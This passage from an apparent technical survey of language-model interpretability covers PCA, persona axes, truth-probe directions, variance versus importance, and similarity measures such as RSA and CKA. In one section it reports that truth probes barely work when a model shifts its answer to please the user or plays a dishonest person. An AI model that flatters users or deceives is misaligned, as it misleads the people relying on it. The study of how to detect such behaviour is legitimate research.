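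The researchers applied this control to eleven features linked to vivid narrative writing. Suppressing these features made the model more like the assistant. At the layer where each had its largest effect, the scores ranged from 1.0 to 3.7. The effects were very consistent across prompts, with p-values below one in a million at most layers. Only the scores, however, show how unusual a feature is among random ones, and about one random feature in six would score at least 1 if the scatter is roughly normal. Picking the best layer for each feature makes high scores even more likely. The control therefore supports the strongest features well but gives hardly any support to the weakest.

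The study also suggests that a single axis is too simple to describe persona. Features for the assistant's typical traits, such as offering help, were active in 82 per cent of assistant replies and 57 per cent of replies in character, but were almost absent when the model wrote stories. A model in character thus keeps many of the assistant's features and adds others. A single position on the axis can't show whether assistant traits have weakened or new ones have appeared.

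One of the added features seems to mark full immersion in a character. In Llama 3.1 8B, such a feature was active in all the role-play replies but never in single assistant replies. Its activation rose from zero to the average role-play level by the fourth turn in twelve emotional conversations, and stayed near zero in twelve neutral ones. This pattern resembles drift along the Assistant Axis. But the model kept giving safety refusals in three of the emotional conversations, so the feature can be active without the expected change in behaviour.

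### Earlier work on truth directions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had used the same tools on true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters simple sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", recorded the hidden state at the full stop and ran PCA separately on each dataset. In the two larger models, the first two components separated true statements from false ones. They had kept topic and sentence structure nearly constant within each dataset, which removed unwanted variation much as averaging does. When they recorded the hidden state at the last word instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes sorted statements by that word.

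The direction that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between types of statement. In the 13B model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, but in the 70B model they were the same. The directions for city statements and their negations were at right angles in one layer of the 13B model and aligned only in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark also tested difference-of-means directions as probes. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95 per cent accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly. They then added or subtracted each direction and measured how far the model's true-or-false answers shifted, where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77 for switching false to true and 0.90 for the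 reverse. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified statements about as accurately but scored only 0.13 and 0.19. The two methods' scores were much closer in the 70B model.

A direction computed from nonfactual text weakens the case that these directions represent truth itself. This direction, the difference of means between likely and unlikely text, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the translation statements used for the test, so pushing towards "likely" may work almost as well as pushing towards "true".

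Later tests found clear limits to transfer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on city statements was almost perfect from layer 4, but up to layer 10 it got nearly every negated statement backwards, with an AUROC near 0, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. Counting was harder, and a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities lie in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Just asking the model whether a statement was correct made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original.

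How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of untruth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical. The probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model changed its answer to please the user or when the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the data worked on every type. This shows that a shared direction exists, but not that it would work on a type left out of the training.

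Studies that did test on new datasets found different results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports gains of 23 to 42 percentage points on two unseen question sets in three chat models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, but at most about 5 points in GPT-2 models.

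Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the differences in transfer (R² = 0.98) with a modified cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The ordinary cosine gave an R² of 0.56. The modified cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the probe trained on that type of data is nearly always right, another probe that agrees with it will also do well. The measure therefore explains transfer but can't be used to predict it for a new type of data, because computing it requires a probe trained on labels of that type.

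Other directions influence the output more than the one that transfers best. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one type of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse.

### Discovery or trained detector

A difference of means is a very simple trained detector. It uses labels to form two groups, and any two groups with different averages will produce a direction. With thousands of coordinates and few examples, even randomly assigned labels can give a direction that separates the training data well. Such a direction therefore counts as a discovery only if it works on new data or changes the output.

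PCA finds its directions without labels, but labels can enter in other ways. Lu and colleagues used them to choose and sort the responses, and Marks and Tegmark built datasets in which little besides truth varied. *How well do truth probes generalise*, an online comparison of probing methods, notes that even its "unsupervised" methods used labels to decide which end of a direction meant "true". PCA can still show how the chosen groups are arranged. The roles fell in much the same order along the first component in three separately trained models, which the choice of roles did not guarantee.

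Learning to predict text may also lead models to develop a truth direction without being trained to do so. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, so whether a passage had been true so far helped predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a direction.

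A detector may also just pick up the wording of the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training classifiers on the text alone. These were 97 to 99 per cent accurate on the number comparisons of Marks and Tegmark, so a good probe score on those datasets is little evidence about the model. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier was 49 per cent accurate while the published probes were 97 per cent accurate, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer.

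Persona measures may be more prone to this problem. Garg also examined published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and social status from the hidden states of Llama 2 Chat. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but text classifiers reached 92 to 98 per cent because the conversations had been written to reveal these attributes. The responses used to compute the role vectors were also written to show a role, and a language model selected them by reading the text. A classifier trained on the wording of these responses would therefore be a natural baseline for the Assistant Axis as a measure of persona.

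## Whether the directions of largest variance matter most for the output

The directions along which hidden states vary most can differ from those that matter most for what the model does, although most readings of a PCA plot rely on the assumption that they are the same. The four-point example showed that they can differ in principle, and experiments show that this also happens in trained networks.

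A direction's importance depends on how far the states vary along it and on how strongly the output responds when they move. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, writes this as

importance = variance × sensitivity

PCA measures the variance along each direction, but not how sensitive the output is to that direction. A direction with a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.01 matters no more than one with a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. Ranking directions by variance therefore ranks them by importance only if sensitivity is roughly equal in all directions, or higher where the variance is higher.

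### Two features that a network computes equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) designed a task in which they knew how important each feature was. They trained a small four-layer network, not a transformer, to answer two yes-or-no questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The trained network answered both questions correctly on every new example, and its last layer computed both answers from the same hidden state with a linear rule.

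The researchers then measured how much of the variance in that hidden state each feature explained. They used regression to predict each unit's activity from the feature's value, and computed the share of the total variance that the predictions captured on new examples. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article on what such results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard one about 5 per cent.

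A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature. With only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Training on more easy features pushed the hard feature into later components.

Both features drove the output. For each one, the researchers shifted the states along the difference of means between inputs with and without the feature. This flipped every answer to the matching question and, unless the shift was extremely large, changed no answers to the other question. Answers about the hard feature flipped with a smaller shift, so the network was more sensitive along the direction with less variance. This is how two features with such different variances can be equally important.

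The gap is partly due to learning order. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network learned the hard one. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, it can detect whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on by combining "at least one is on" with "not both are on", or by combining "only X is on" with "only Y is on".

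| Inputs on | At least one, not both | Only X, only Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| X | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The encoding in the middle column gives the same values for X alone and Y alone, while the one on the right gives the same values for neither and both. Each discards information that the other keeps, so no formula can convert one into the other. A large network can mix such encodings, which spreads the computation for one feature over many directions. A regression on the final answer misses much of that computation, so the researchers also ran a regression on every combination of the inputs that determine the hard feature. When they combined this measure with hard-first training, the gap disappeared.

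Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, even though the network computed both perfectly. In small transformers trained on letter sequences, features the models had to output earlier generally explained more variance.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. It reversed slightly in networks trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. All these networks were small and were trained on artificial tasks, so the experiments show that variance can be a poor guide to importance, but not how often this happens in large language models.

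The same bias can mislead researchers who compare models by the pattern of distances between their hidden states. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

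Lampinen, Chan and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how little the visible structure of a system's states can, in theory, reveal about its computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A toy version that supports only multiplication replaces each number with the remainder when its cube is divided by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. Multiplying 8 by 27 gives 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, the code for 6. Someone who saw only 8, 27 and 18 would have trouble recognising the multiplication. Full schemes can run any calculation this way, so a system can compute with features that no simple analysis of its states would reveal. However, these schemes are too slow for most practical uses, and nothing suggests that language models work like this.

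### Keeping or removing the top directions

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the directions of largest variance matter most for a language model's output. They either removed those directions from the hidden states or kept only those directions, then measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science exam questions where random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

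| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the full range of directions, and that measures such as effective rank are therefore better than a count of the top few. The poor scores with only ten directions kept are weak evidence for this, because Pythia-1B has 2,048 directions and would probably fail with any ten, which leave out 99.5 per cent of them. Comparing the top ten directions with ten random ones would show whether the top ones are better or worse.

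The scores after removing the top ten are more informative, because they show that the model can do this task without its directions of highest variance. The result may not extend to ordinary text. A SciQ score depends only on which of four answers the model ranks highest, so removing a direction that raises or lowers all four equally has no effect. Predicting the next word is more demanding, and Macocco and colleagues found that some models do it much less accurately without the outlier dimensions that raise the probability of common words. The top principal components may have a similar role, though they are not the same as outlier dimensions.

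Salfati ran a similar test on next-word prediction in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal, where lower is better). Keeping only 8 of 768 components in layers 3 to 8 preserved about 95 per cent of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 components preserved about 99.9 per cent of the variance, but perplexity still rose to 145.

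These percentages are less surprising given GPT-2's massive activations. The 95 per cent of the variance that Salfati kept is probably mostly the difference between the first token and the rest, which dominated the variance in Delisle and Tan's tests of GPT-2. A direction can account for nearly all the variance because of one token per text and still have little effect on the predictions at the other positions.

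Salfati added a little noise along each direction, found that the average sensitivity was about the same for all of them, and concluded that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, the formula makes importance exactly as concentrated as variance. This conflict may arise because the variance and the sensitivity come from different tokens, which averages over all tokens can't show.

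Larger models also depend on both high-variance and low-variance directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The unembedding direction of the token a model was about to choose was nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variance. This alone is weak evidence, since most pairs of directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

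Guda's interventions are more informative. After setting aside the direction of the predicted token, Guda ran PCA on the differences between prompts and rotated the hidden states within groups of components. Rotating the group with the highest variance changed the output immediately, and often changed what kind of task the model appeared to be doing. Rotating the next group changed the output only several tokens later. High variance therefore indicated immediate influence on the text, but the models also needed the remaining directions, which had little variance each, at every step of generation.

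### Small changes to the logits that change the prediction

Researchers also rank directions by how much the unembedding matrix amplifies them. Moving the final hidden state one unit along a singular direction of this matrix moves the logits by a distance equal to that direction's singular value. This ranking depends only on the model's weights, whereas variance also depends on which texts are used to produce the hidden states.

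In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested whether changes that barely move the logits also barely change the prediction, using ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu sorted the singular directions of the unembedding matrix by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. The bottom band holds the smallest 5 per cent, or 205 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state that lay in this band with its average over other documents, then compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length.

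In every model, the bottom-band changes moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times more (about 3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models). They also changed the most probable token in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for the random changes.

To see how this is possible, suppose a model reads "She poured the milk into the" and gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Let δ be the change in a token's logit. The logit distance D adds up the squared changes over the whole vocabulary, after subtracting any change shared by all tokens. The Fisher term F weights each token by its probability p:

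D = Σ δ²

F = ½ Σ p (δ − m)², where m = Σ pδ

For small changes, F closely approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. If the logit of "cup" rises by ε and that of "glass" falls by ε, the distance D is ε² + ε² = 2ε². The weighted mean m is zero, so F is ½(½ε² + ½ε²) = ε²/2. When ε is 0.5, the probability of "cup" rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

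| Change to the logits | D | F |
|---|---|---|
| "Cup" up by ε, "glass" down by ε | 2ε² | ε²/2 |
| "Cup" and "glass" both up by ε | about 2ε² | 0 |
| One improbable token up by ε, another down by ε | 2ε² | about 0 |

All three changes move the logits by about the same distance, but only the one that separates the two likely words affects the prediction. A singular value, like D, weights all of Pythia-1B's roughly 50,000 tokens equally. A direction that separates "cup" from "glass" but changes few other logits will therefore have a small singular value, even though it can determine the next word.

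For each band, Xu divided F by D to get the effect per unit of logit distance, then compared this ratio with the ratio for random changes. Xu calls the result the consequence spectrum. Over most bands, the ratio stayed within about a factor of two of the random value. It rose steeply over the last few bands and was highest at the bottom in every model, where it was 12 to 38 times the random value in one set of tests. Small singular values can't produce this rise by themselves, because scaling a change scales D and F equally and leaves their ratio the same.

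Xu also tested directly whether these directions matter because they separate the few plausible words. The share of the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens that lay in the bottom band was several times the 5 per cent expected by chance. When Xu raised the softmax temperature to spread the probability over many more tokens, bottom-band changes had less effect than random ones. Both results fit this explanation.

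The average hides the fact that the bottom band matters a great deal in some contexts but hardly more than random directions in a typical one. The bottom-band change had a larger total effect on the prediction than random changes in only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, depending on the model. Its effect on the loss was even more uneven. The tenth of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for 63 to 115 per cent of the total excess (the share exceeds 100 per cent when the other documents have a negative total).

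In the layers just before the output, the bottom band, which the unembedding amplifies least, held 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance in the hidden states, so Xu's result does not show that directions of low variance are important. Xu also ran the same test on the directions of highest variance and found that changes along them altered the prediction 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of equal length. At the final hidden state, variance was a useful guide to importance, while the size of the singular value alone was a poor one.

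A compression test by Xu supports this. Removing the 20 per cent of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing a random 20 per cent (a nat is a unit of surprisal, about 1.44 bits). Choosing directions by the expected Fisher term raised the loss less than random choice in all ten models. A method that combined the unembedding's amplification with the variance of the states, which is close to the formula of variance times sensitivity, raised it even less in nine of them.

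Inside a model, too, the directions with the largest singular values are not always the ones that matter most for the output. *Beyond Components* (2025) decomposed individual attention heads and feed-forward networks into singular directions, and trained a mask to select the few that a task needed. These directions preserved the model's output much better than similar selections made by largest singular value or at random.

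### Testing a high-variance direction

Variance can suggest which directions to test, even if it does not measure their importance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out that the easy feature in their small network did cause one of its answers, so a researcher who found it with PCA would have found something true. Ignoring variance would also be a problem, because most directions in a hidden state may be noise. In their small network, the last layer can respond to at most two dimensions of the hidden state.

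Variance can also affect later processing. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on the network's hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared about 1,000 directions per layer in a language model and found that changes along high-variance directions tended to survive the middle feed-forward networks better than those along low-variance ones. Changes along directions built to represent a concept survived about as well as changes along principal components of similar variance, so the concept directions' advantage over random directions seems tied to their variance rather than their meaning.

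Changing some of the directions found with PCA does change the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used PCA to find a direction that separates languages in the hidden states. Adding this direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote. But removing it did not completely erase language identity, so the models must also represent language elsewhere.

Other directions have little effect on the output even when they clearly carry information. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found directions in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that represent the entropy of the model's own predictions. When the researchers steered the hidden states towards entropies between 0 and 0.93 nats, the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. Steering along directions for surprise, by contrast, changed the entropy by roughly the intended amount. A plot of hidden states coloured by entropy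 could therefore look convincing even if the model barely uses the plotted direction to set its entropy.

To test a candidate direction, a researcher has to change the hidden states along it and measure the effect on the output. That effect needs to exceed the effect of random changes of the same length, since almost any large change affects the output. The length should also be realistic. It can be kept realistic by swapping in the component from another input, as Xu did in a further check, although the resulting combination may never occur naturally. Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

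The output measure should match the claim. For claims about the next-token distribution, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the change in loss, and should report it for each input because a few extreme cases can account for most of an average. For claims about a specific concept, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures the change in the probability of words that express the concept and adds up the effect over the tokens the model then generates.

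The test also has to use the right layer and token. In the calendar task, Haim and McNamee could change the answer by editing the token for the starting month, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, or by editing the last token, mainly in the final third. A single failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer or token.

Even a successful test covers only the directions that the researcher found with PCA. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues also warn that a strong push along one direction can overwhelm other mechanisms, making that direction look like the only cause. They recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known directions explain. In the small network, steering along the easy feature never changes an answer to the hard question, so the researcher can infer that another feature remains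 to be found.

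## Comparing similarity between hidden states with the model's own judgements

Another way to connect hidden states with behaviour is to test whether items a model treats as similar also have similar hidden states. The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. It computes one table of similarities between items from their hidden states and a second from the model's behaviour, then correlates the two.

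Suppose the items are "cat", "dog" and "hammer". For each pair of items, the first table shows the cosine between their hidden states. The second shows the overlap between the words the model gives when asked what goes with each item. The numbers in both tables are invented.

| Pair | Hidden states | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| dog, hammer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| cat, hammer | 0.2 | 0.1 |

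The hidden-state column has a mean of 0.5, so its values deviate from the mean by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The behaviour column has a mean of 0.3, and its values deviate by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the products gives 0.12 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.18. Dividing this by √(0.18 × 0.24) to adjust for the spread of each column gives a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

RSA can compare a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with a list of word counts because it doesn't match individual coordinates. The correlation stays the same if every similarity in one table rises by the same amount.

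### Word associations in eight models

In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues applied RSA to eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. They collected more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks from psychology. In forced choice, the model had to pick the two of 16 candidate words most closely related to a cue word. Each cue had 313 trials, which together presented every other noun as a candidate exactly once. In free association, the model was given only the cue and named five words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue. Each task gave a little over 600 usable responses per cue.

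For each cue, the researchers counted how often the model gave each response, then gave less weight to responses that were common across all cues. The behavioural similarity of two cues is the cosine between their weighted counts. "Dog" and "wolf" are therefore similar if the model picks the same words for both, even if it never picks one for the other.

They recorded each noun's hidden states in ordinary web sentences (averaged over 50 sentences), in a question about the word's meaning, and in the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the mean state at each layer before computing cosines.

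High agreement between the tables could simply reflect facts about English, so the study included three baselines. FastText is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and BERT is an early transformer. The third baseline, the consensus, averages the similarities from all layers of the other seven models. These are the mean correlations with hidden-state similarity over all models, layers and settings:

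| Source of the second table | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice predicts hidden-state similarity clearly better than both word-vector baselines, while free association does slightly worse than FastText, which contains no information about the model. The consensus does much better than either task. Schiekiera and colleagues note that forced choice recovers about 58 per cent of the consensus's correlation, but it explains only about a third as much variance (18 per cent against 55).

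The match also depends on the layer and on the text around the word, so testing only one layer and one prompt can mislead. When the prompt focused on the word itself, agreement with forced choice peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the network. With states averaged over web sentences, it peaked at about 72 per cent, and the mean correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.46 with the task instructions. Across models and settings, the mean correlation ranged from 0.08 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.55 in Gemma 2 9B.

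### Why forced choice agrees better

The researchers attribute the gap between the tasks mainly to how much the responses overlap. In forced choice, the model judges every cue against the same 4,999 words, so any two cues have many judgements in common. In free association, it can answer with any word, and the models produced between 12,000 and 32,000 different words in total. But they gave only about 22 different words per cue, because they mostly repeated the same answers when asked again. Two related cues may therefore share only one or two responses, or none, which makes the measured similarity between them very noisy.

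Two further results support this explanation. Compressing the free-association table to a few hundred dimensions, which merges responses that occur with similar cues, improved its agreement with the hidden states, but the same compression made little difference for forced choice. And when the researchers compared only each word's five nearest neighbours, forced choice shared 20 per cent of them with the hidden states and free association shared 18 per cent. Free association identifies the words most closely related to a given word, but it gives little information about how unrelated words compare.

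However, the tasks also differ in their instructions. In the forced-choice task, the model is told to pick the words "most similar or closely related", which is close to what a cosine measures, whereas in free association it is told to give whatever comes to mind. The study did not separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of choosing from a fixed list.

### Predicting held-out words

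Schiekiera and colleagues then tested whether adding behaviour to the baselines improves predictions of hidden-state similarity. They fitted a regression on pairs drawn from 80 per cent of the words and tested it on pairs drawn from the rest. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, the mean R² was 0.569. Adding forced choice raised it by 0.022, and adding free association raised it by 0.002. Adding both gave 0.587, slightly below the score with only forced choice added, which can happen on held-out data.

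Forced choice accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation that the baselines miss. The gain was much larger in some cases, reaching 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B with states averaged over web sentences. Forced-choice responses do differ between models. A classifier identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for free association. But most of the differences between models' choices seem to have little to do with the cosines between each model's hidden states.

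The regression also predicts hidden-state similarity from behaviour, not behaviour from hidden-state similarity. Hidden-state similarity would be a good measure of behaviour only if it predicted a model's choices better than FastText or another model's hidden states do. The study did not test this, and it did not alter any hidden states to see whether the choices changed.

### How cosine similarity can mislead

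The gain from forced choice shrank from 0.022 to 0.004 when the researchers did not subtract the mean state first. Without this step, a few coordinates can dominate the cosine, which is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, although they have opposite values on the second coordinate. The first coordinate contributes 100/101 to the cosine, and the second contributes −1/101. Researchers call hidden states anisotropic when the cosines between randomly chosen states are high on average, meaning that the states tend to point in similar directions.

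Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine between random tokens into the contribution from each coordinate, for four early transformers with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. A single coordinate supplied 99.0 per cent of the average in layer 10 of XLNet and 99.6 per cent in layer 11. Three coordinates supplied 97 per cent in the last layer of GPT-2.

The large coordinates also varied a lot between tokens. If each had the same value for every token, it would raise all the cosines together and do little harm to RSA. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted just one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in the old ones, so different token pairs counted as similar. The coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

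They then set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. But Macocco and colleagues found that removing outlier dimensions from the last layer made several newer models much worse at predicting text. Even in those models, cosine similarity weights coordinates by their size, not by their effect on the output.

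Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which puts all coordinates on the same scale. Before this correction, one coordinate in XLNet's last layer averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Standardising brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer of the four models, and the late layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, then did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also had very high variance. However, these results measure agreement with people, and standardising may not bring cosines closer to the model's own behaviour. It gives coordinates that have little effect on the model's output as much weight as those that have a large effect.

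### Newer models

Many newer models are just as anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines above 0.85 in the middle layers of all five model families, and 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In most families, the average dropped sharply in the last two layers. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), even unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models. But *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found an average of about 0.2 between the last hidden states of different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, compared with about 0.8 in Pythia.

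The choice of tokens matters here, as it does for PCA. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging hidden states over all tokens, including the first, gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any two words, because the first token's state had a very large norm and dominated the average.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly by how well they matched human labels for sentence pairs. In the ten models with well-spread variance, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, including Qwen2.5-7B, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. The best alternatives, such as comparing the rank order of the coordinates, limit the influence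 of very large values. The gain tended to be larger in models where the largest coordinate held more of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Removing the top directions restored most of cosine's performance in the affected models, which suggests that those directions caused cosine's weaker results.

Corrections for anisotropy have to be made to the hidden states, not to the finished similarity table. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared tables of similarities between 21 emotions in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The base version of Gemma 3 1B had an anisotropy of 0.997, and its table correlated at only about 0.20 with any other model's. Rescaling the table could not raise these correlations, because shifting or rescaling all the entries together leaves a correlation unchanged.

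### Similarity between two models and agreement in their outputs

Researchers also use similarity tables to compare two models, and then ask whether models with similar hidden states behave alike. The most common index is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it takes the hidden states for the same set of texts, subtracts their mean, and makes a table of the dot products between texts. If K and L are the two tables, then

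CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine between the tables, each flattened into a vector. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 such indices on groups of ten models that differed only in their random seed. For BERT models trained to judge whether a film review is positive, pairs with a higher CKA gave more similar probabilities, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was 0.44 for RSA and 0.56 for an index that compares each text's nearest neighbours. But neither CKA nor RSA tracked differences in accuracy (−0.06 and −0.23). Accuracy is a coarser test, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. The setting also favoured the indices, because they compared states at the last layer, which the classifier takes as its direct input.

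Hidden states can be more similar when models from different developers disagree than when they agree. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they computed CKA separately on the problems where the two gave the same answer and on those where they differed. CKA averaged 0.906 when the answers were the same and 0.951 when they differed. The average was highest, at 0.959, when both models were wrong.

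These scores come from different sets of problems, and CKA depends on the texts used to compute it. If the problems that divide models also differ in topic or format, that alone could produce the gap. The pattern also varied by subject, with CKA clearly higher on problems that most models failed in science and truthfulness, but lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89) in mathematics. The study gives good reason not to treat a high CKA as a sign that models' outputs agree, but weaker evidence that similar states go with disagreement.

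High similarity scores are even less impressive when compared with an untrained baseline. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between networks with random weights, compared with 0.612 between the trained models. Much of the similarity must come from the shared architecture and input. An index can also miss differences in what models compute when the models have an easy feature in common. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann's small networks looked alike when they shared only such a feature.

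Another reason is that a single index mostly reflects broad distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models with a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby texts. The average correlation between two models was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts, but about 0.10 when only the closest 0.5 per cent of neighbours counted. Two models can agree that a recipe is unlike a legal contract but disagree about which of two recipes is closer to a third. A choice between plausible answers may well depend on such fine distinctions.

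Similarity may be more informative about how two models work together. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters play games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. The fitted number of correct guesses rose by about 66 per cent from the least to the most similar pair. Similar pairs also earned more in two games about sharing money, even after the researchers adjusted for how far apart the two models' choices were. In a numbers game, similarity had no significant effect after the same adjustment. When pairs brainstormed stories or haiku, the more similar ones produced fewer distinct results.

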